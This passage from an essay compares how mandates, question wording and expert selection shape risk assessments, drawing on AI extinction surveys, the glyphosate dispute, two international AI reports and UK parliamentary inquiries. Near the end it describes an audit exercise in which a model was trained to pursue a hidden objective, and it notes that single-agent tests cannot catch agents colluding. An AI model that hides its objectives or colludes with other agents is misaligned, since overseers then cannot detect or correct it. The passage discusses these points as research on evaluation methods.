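| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median answer to the second question was twice as high as the median for the first, although the two groups' answers differed less than this suggests. The medians look inconsistent because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route should be no more likely than extinction from AI in general. But many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. The share who said 10% or more differed by only four percentage points between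 the groups, and with samples of this size chance could account for that.

Grace concludes that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, however the question is worded. That is fair for these four questions, but all four mention extinction and require a percentage, so the answers don't show what researchers would have written if nobody had raised the subject.

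Changing the answer format might change the estimates far more. Grace discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) showed people the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than in the usual format. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

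Grace doubts that her results have this problem. As far as she knows, nobody else has found the effect, and researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. These points are reasonable, but they don't replace running the experiment on AI researchers. If it gave the same result, a mandate's rule on how to express probabilities could matter more than its whole list of hazards.

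The choice of experts can also affect a risk assessment. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Because two groups can differ eightfold on the same question, we can learn little about the effect of mandates by comparing panels with different members, unless their assessments differ by a very large amount.

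Wording can also affect who takes part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer because he thought many took an "existential-risk perspective". Only about 15% of those invited responded. Grace's best evidence against a serious bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

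### What researchers mention without a list

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

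O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but the figure depends on how they sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although some of those answers describe much the same fear. Together with extinction, these categories make up at most 10.4% (less if some answers had more than one label), about as many as named malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that more people worried about control or alignment.

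The 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% in the AI Impacts survey is a probability, so treating them as rival estimates would be a mistake. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of more misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as the bigger worry. The same views would then make her appear unconcerned about extinction in one survey and alarmed by it in the other.

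The two surveys agree on some points. AI Impacts also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion (79%). So a group interested in existential risk and a group critical of that interest both found that misinformation ranked among the top concerns.

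The more reliable difference is in which concerns people mentioned at all. The 11 scenarios did not include privacy, the environmental cost of AI, hype or the public's misunderstanding of the technology. Respondents could add their own scenario, but only 115 (about 9%) did. When O'Donovan and colleagues provided no list, 5.4% named public misunderstanding as their greatest worry, 5.1% hype and 4.0% privacy. This fits the fault-tree experiments, in which a line for "all other problems" did little to make people account for the causes left off the list.

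O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the same researchers a closed question, which comes closer to a clean test because it compares answers from the same people. When given a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. The list seems to have reminded people of a problem that few would have raised first. The comparison is imperfect because people could choose several items from the list but had to name one thing in the open question.

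The respondents to both surveys may also be unrepresentative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. More than three quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results describe industry researchers less well.

### Glyphosate: two agencies and one weedkiller

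Surveys of individuals can't show what happens when official bodies with different mandates assess the same danger. The best-known case is the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

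IARC and EFSA disagreed about whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, so the common explanation that they answered different questions does not account for the conflict. A hazard is a substance that can cause cancer under some circumstances, and EFSA said glyphosate was unlikely to be one. IARC identifies hazards but doesn't estimate how many people will get cancer. EFSA also had to consider how much of the substance people encounter, because it was advising on whether to renew a pesticide's approval.

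The remits of IARC and EFSA also covered different substances. IARC considered pure glyphosate and the products that farmers spray, which contain other ingredients. EFSA assessed pure glyphosate, as European pesticide law required. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also had unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted.

| Evidence | IARC | EFSA | Main source of the difference |
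|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | Limited evidence of a link to lymphoma | Very limited evidence | Judgement, on much the same studies |
| Studies of rats and mice | Sufficient evidence of cancer | No evidence of cancer | Studies admitted, and how to interpret them |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Unlikely | Remit and studies admitted |

One way to estimate how much each difference mattered is to remove it and see whether the verdicts would still conflict. If IARC had ignored all the evidence of DNA damage, where products with other ingredients mattered most, its verdict would have been the same. Under its rules, limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals normally lead to "probably carcinogenic".

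The human studies are harder to separate from the remit because farmers are exposed to the products rather than the pure chemical. If IARC had set those studies aside too, the animal evidence alone would normally have led to "possibly carcinogenic", which is one step lower but still conflicts with EFSA's verdict. The wider remit could therefore explain at most part of the gap.

IARC and EFSA disagreed mainly about the animal studies, which tested glyphosate itself, so other ingredients were not at issue. EFSA had more of these studies, which made an isolated increase in tumours look less convincing. The agencies also interpreted the same results differently. IARC gave weight to tests of whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA acknowledged that some of these trends were statistically significant, but gave more weight to direct comparisons between dosed and undosed animals,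 to inconsistencies between studies, and to the very high doses at which the tumours appeared.

The agencies might have disagreed even with identical remits and files. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed, because having more studies also changes how an expert interprets each one. The remit seems to have mattered less than the popular account suggests, while the studies each agency admitted and its scientific judgement seem to have mattered more.

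A later assessment better illustrates how a remit limits a conclusion. In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts for the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diets. This conclusion is compatible with IARC's, since a substance can be dangerous to someone who sprays it every week and harmless as a trace in bread. But because IARC is part of the World Health Organization, a reader who saw only the two headlines would think the organization had contradicted itself.

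### Two AI assessments and one chair

The two international assessments of AI offer a similar comparison. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, covers only general-purpose AI. The UN Panel's report, published that July, covers civilian AI more widely. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chaired the UN Panel.

The Safety Report has sections on eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses all eight and adds many others, including environmental damage, surveillance, discrimination, children's rights and the neglect of most of the world's languages.

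Some of the additions are immediate dangers that an assessment of the most capable systems could easily miss. The Panel cites machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also cites an estimate that people have made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. A more capable model might translate better, so testing only the most capable systems could make the translation problem look solved while clinics kept using worse tools.

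The wider scope did not make the Panel's wording consistently stronger, though the Panel did sound more worried about loss of control. The Safety Report had judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving. The Panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that present oversight cannot manage it adequately.

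The Panel was, if anything, more cautious than the Safety Report about biological weapons. The Safety Report stressed that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, whereas the Panel left open how great the danger was.

The two reviews reached similar conclusions about jobs. Both described signs of trouble for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but neither found a clear overall loss of employment. The Panel cited a relative decline in employment of about 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in such occupations, and Danish data that showed almost no effect.

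The mandates are only one possible reason for these differences. The teams also differed, although the Panel used the Safety Report as a source, which would tend to make the two assessments agree.

The Panel also had newer evidence. It describes how AI models helped raise the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, which the Safety Report's team could not have known in February. But experts' overall views don't necessarily change much in five months. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale that runs to 10.

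Neither assessment gives an overall probability for loss of control or for a biological catastrophe. Both describe risk in words, and a phrase like "grows significantly" might mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 30%. The Panel covers more subjects, but it doesn't quantify the risks in those either. For instance, it reports that AI is using more energy and water, but also that there is no standard way to measure the damage across a system's whole life.

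### The British plan and parliament's inquiries

Parliamentary committees usually choose their own subjects and questions, which makes them a natural comparison for reviews ordered by a minister. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on the governance of AI in August 2023. The report listed 12 challenges, including bias, privacy, access to data and computing power, legal liability, employment and threats to human life.

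Matt Clifford's AI plan also discussed data and computing power at length, mainly as things the country needed for growth. It did not give comparable attention to lost jobs or legal liability, as one would expect from the terms of his commission.

However, the committee's mandate was not fully open, because its members had chosen to study governance and so were bound to look for problems that governments might need to solve. Unlike Clifford, they were also politicians and had no duty to produce a plan for growth, and they reported more than a year before he did. Parliament supplied some of what the plan left out, but given these differences, the comparison does not show that Clifford would have written the committee's report if given its question.

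Wider questions do not necessarily produce more alarming answers. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It considered existential risk and judged it almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within ten. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risk but not to let it distract from opportunities and more immediate harms.

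Clifford offered no comparable estimate. The peers, who were free to examine the gravest danger, gave ministers a reason to worry less about it in the near term. Their judgement included dates, so later events can test it. If a narrow mandate leaves such a danger out, readers may imagine that the experts thought it negligible or were hiding something serious.

### Open-ended audits of AI models

Tests of AI models could provide much better evidence, because researchers can give several teams the same model and know in advance what is wrong with it. In an open-ended audit, a team looks for whatever problems the model has, rather than for the problems specified by a fixed test list.

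A 2025 exercise by Anthropic came close to the right design. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

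The exercise showed that an open-ended audit can uncover a problem that nobody had described to the auditors. No team worked from a fixed list, so it is unclear whether a list would have missed the problem. The teams also differed in what they could examine, which seems to have mattered a lot. An open question may be of little use to an evaluator who cannot examine the model's internals.

A better experiment would vary both the teams' instructions and their access. For example, 20 teams could each receive a model with a different mix of planted faults, some on a standard test list and some not. Ten teams would run the list and ten would search freely, and half of each group would have full access. The researchers could then count the faults each team found. The teams with the list would probably find more of the listed faults, since they would waste less time, while the free searchers would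 probably find more of the others. The size of each advantage would help a safety institute decide how to divide its staff between the two methods.

There is a logical reason to expect a fixed list of tests to miss some faults. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that testing one AI agent at a time cannot reveal dangers that arise when several interact, such as collusion. An institute whose list contains only single-agent tests would not find collusion, however carefully it ran them. An important advantage of a fixed list, though, is that another laboratory can repeat the same tests next year and see whether models have improved. Two open-ended audits may reach different results only because the auditors had different ideas.

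### Coverage and size

The reliable difference is in coverage. Researchers given a blank space named worries missing from the list of 11, and the UN Panel covered subjects that the Safety Report had set aside. This is partly true almost by definition, since a body with a wider subject will discuss more things. But a wider mandate does not always widen coverage, because a body can treat instructions to consider other subjects as a formality, as the Swedish commissions did.

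No comparison has shown that an open mandate changes experts' estimates of the size of a given risk. The AI Impacts results show that wording can change an estimate substantially, but every version of the questions was narrow. In the glyphosate case, the experts and the evidence changed along with the remit. Most of the reports on AI give no numbers to compare.

An economic study that the UN Panel cites suggests that changing the question could have a modest effect on the size of risk estimates. Its organisers asked economists and others to forecast American productivity, first without conditions and then assuming rapid AI progress. The assumption raised the economists' median forecast for annual growth by 2030 from 1.2% to about 2%. But most of the disagreement was between experts considering the same scenario. If risk estimates behave the same way, changing the question will move the average,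 but the choice of experts will matter more.

Commissioners could make this question much easier to answer by requiring every body that assesses AI to estimate the chance of the same three or four harms by the same date, in the same format. These estimates would be in addition to whatever else each body is asked. After a few years, researchers could compare the estimates from narrow and open mandates, though they would still have to allow for differences in membership and evidence.
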